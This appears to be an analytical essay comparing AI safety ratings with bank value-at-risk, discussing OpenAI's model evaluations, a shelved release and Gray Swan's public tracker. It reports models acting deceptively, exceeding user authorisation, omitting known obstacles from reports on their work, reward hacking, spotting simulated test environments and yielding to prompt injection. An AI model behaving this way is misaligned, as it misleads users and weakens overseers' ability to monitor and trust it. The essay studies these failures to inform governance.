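VaR is an amount of money, so a bank can compare it with its actual profit or loss each trading day. A director can also compare a VaR of $66 million with the bank's capital and ask whether the bank could afford to lose several times as much. AI safety scores are not amounts of money and have no equivalent daily result to be compared with, so a director has no similar way to judge whether a company could withstand the risks behind a C+.

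Errors may also last longer. Even if each day of an AI model's use produced a clear result, developers replace their models so quickly that little evidence would build up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its successor on 17 November, 75 days later. A bank that changed its 99% VaR model that often would have only about 50 trading days on which to judge each version. A clean record would then be weak evidence of accuracy, because an accurate model would have a 61% chance of no exceptions in that time, and a model that produced exceptions at twice the intended rate would still have a 36% chance.

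OpenAI has a method that resembles historical simulation, in which banks apply past price changes to today's portfolio. The company takes past conversations, removes details that identify the users, and has a new model continue from the same point. For work with computer tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this method to forecast how the model would misbehave during the company's own coding work.

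AI developers can compare such a forecast with what happens next, which makes it the closest thing they have to a backtest. Like historical simulation, it is limited to situations that have already come up. Inconsistencies in the simulated tools can also allow the model to detect that the situation is artificial.

People often mistake VaR for the most a bank can lose. An AI safety score has no unit, which may protect readers from that mistake, since a letter grade would be hard to read as a maximum loss. However, a bank whose VaR is badly wrong will usually find out from its losses within a year or two, and a company whose safety score is too favorable might not.

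### How OpenAI responded to bad results

AI developers publish more than their overall verdicts. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections on jailbreaks, false statements, deception of users, obeying restrictions and communication between agents, and it includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI also disclosed in the card's summary that the model's behaviour was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A director who read the card would know far more about the model than JPMorgan's directors knew about the Chief Investment Office, but the card is so long that directors might not read it.

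OpenAI has acted on unfavourable results too. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

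Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model got better at finishing its tasks but worse at respecting limits. An average might have hidden the decline. If its score for finishing tasks had risen by ten points, and its scores for respecting limits and reporting honestly had each fallen by five, the mean of the three would have stayed the same. OpenAI looked at the results separately and gave up a planned product, which counts against the claim that developers find reasons to dismiss every bad number.

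A single overall risk level can also prompt action. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The level gave a warning, as JPMorgan's old VaR model did when it showed a breach in January 2012.

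It is less clear how firm OpenAI's bar is. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.1 had fallen short in two areas, one of which was honest reporting. OpenAI may still have fixed much of that fault, because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, rather than with GPT-6.1.

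These decisions also came after a summer of incidents, when OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful. They were responses to bad results, so they do not test the false-comfort argument, which is about good results. Testing it would require knowing which questions people at OpenAI did not ask when a model passed.

### The debate over simple public ratings

Supporters of public ratings mostly intend them for customers and competitors. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. He also argues that a business running a model on its own computers needs to know how the model behaves without the developer's extra protections.

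This is a good argument, since most customers can't run such tests and developers otherwise supply most of the public results. The Frontier Model Forum proposes its jailbreak rating for a related reason, because many companies have their own scales and a shared one would let security teams at different firms discuss the same problem. The forum modelled the rating on a common one for software vulnerabilities. It is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

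A single safety rating for Google would also hide a weakness and a strength that Gray Swan found in Google's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, while the lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

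The figures depend on how hard the testers try, just as VaR depends on its period. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, then with 150 attempts they would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ ≈ 21%

of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher. Gray Swan itself found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

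Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia, which had one of the worst results for reward hacking and the worst for prompt injection.

The main argument against simple ratings is that no single kind of evidence is enough. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring, experiments and adversarial audits, and says that its decisions rest on much more than test scores. This method is sound, but it also suits OpenAI because it makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to check. They can compare a published score with a published threshold more easily than they can assess a judgement based on a large body of partly private evidence.

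Others object to how readers interpret a grade. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasts Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index with a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a girls' school in Iran. The institute's reviewers had criticised the company's military work, so the full report contained a warning that the ranking omitted. Although Anthropic earned only a C+, Krishan called it the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, if only to question that label.

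Customers and boards need different reports. A simple grade with the results for each hazard underneath is probably useful to customers, despite its faults. Directors can ask for more information, and they are responsible for things a product rating does not cover, such as the company's internal tests.

### What AI companies' directors make of the scores

Krishan's article gives a small hint of how readers can turn a mediocre grade into praise, but it isn't evidence about directors, who may understand the scores better than journalists do or be more suspicious of them after the incidents of 2026. A good safety score plausibly leads directors to believe more than they should, given how easily people at UBS trusted an AAA rating. But no one has tested whether that belief stops them from asking questions, or whether a fuller report would change their decisions.

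The accord may eventually provide some evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the accord's commitments do not seem to go much further than what the leading companies were already doing. But the accord's board committees would have both an internal and an external account to compare. If a company's own staff report a low risk and an outside evaluator reports a gap in monitoring, the minutes should show whether anyone asked about the difference. Companies rarely publish such minutes, though, and most of what outsiders know about who asked what at UBS and JPMorgan came from investigations after the losses.
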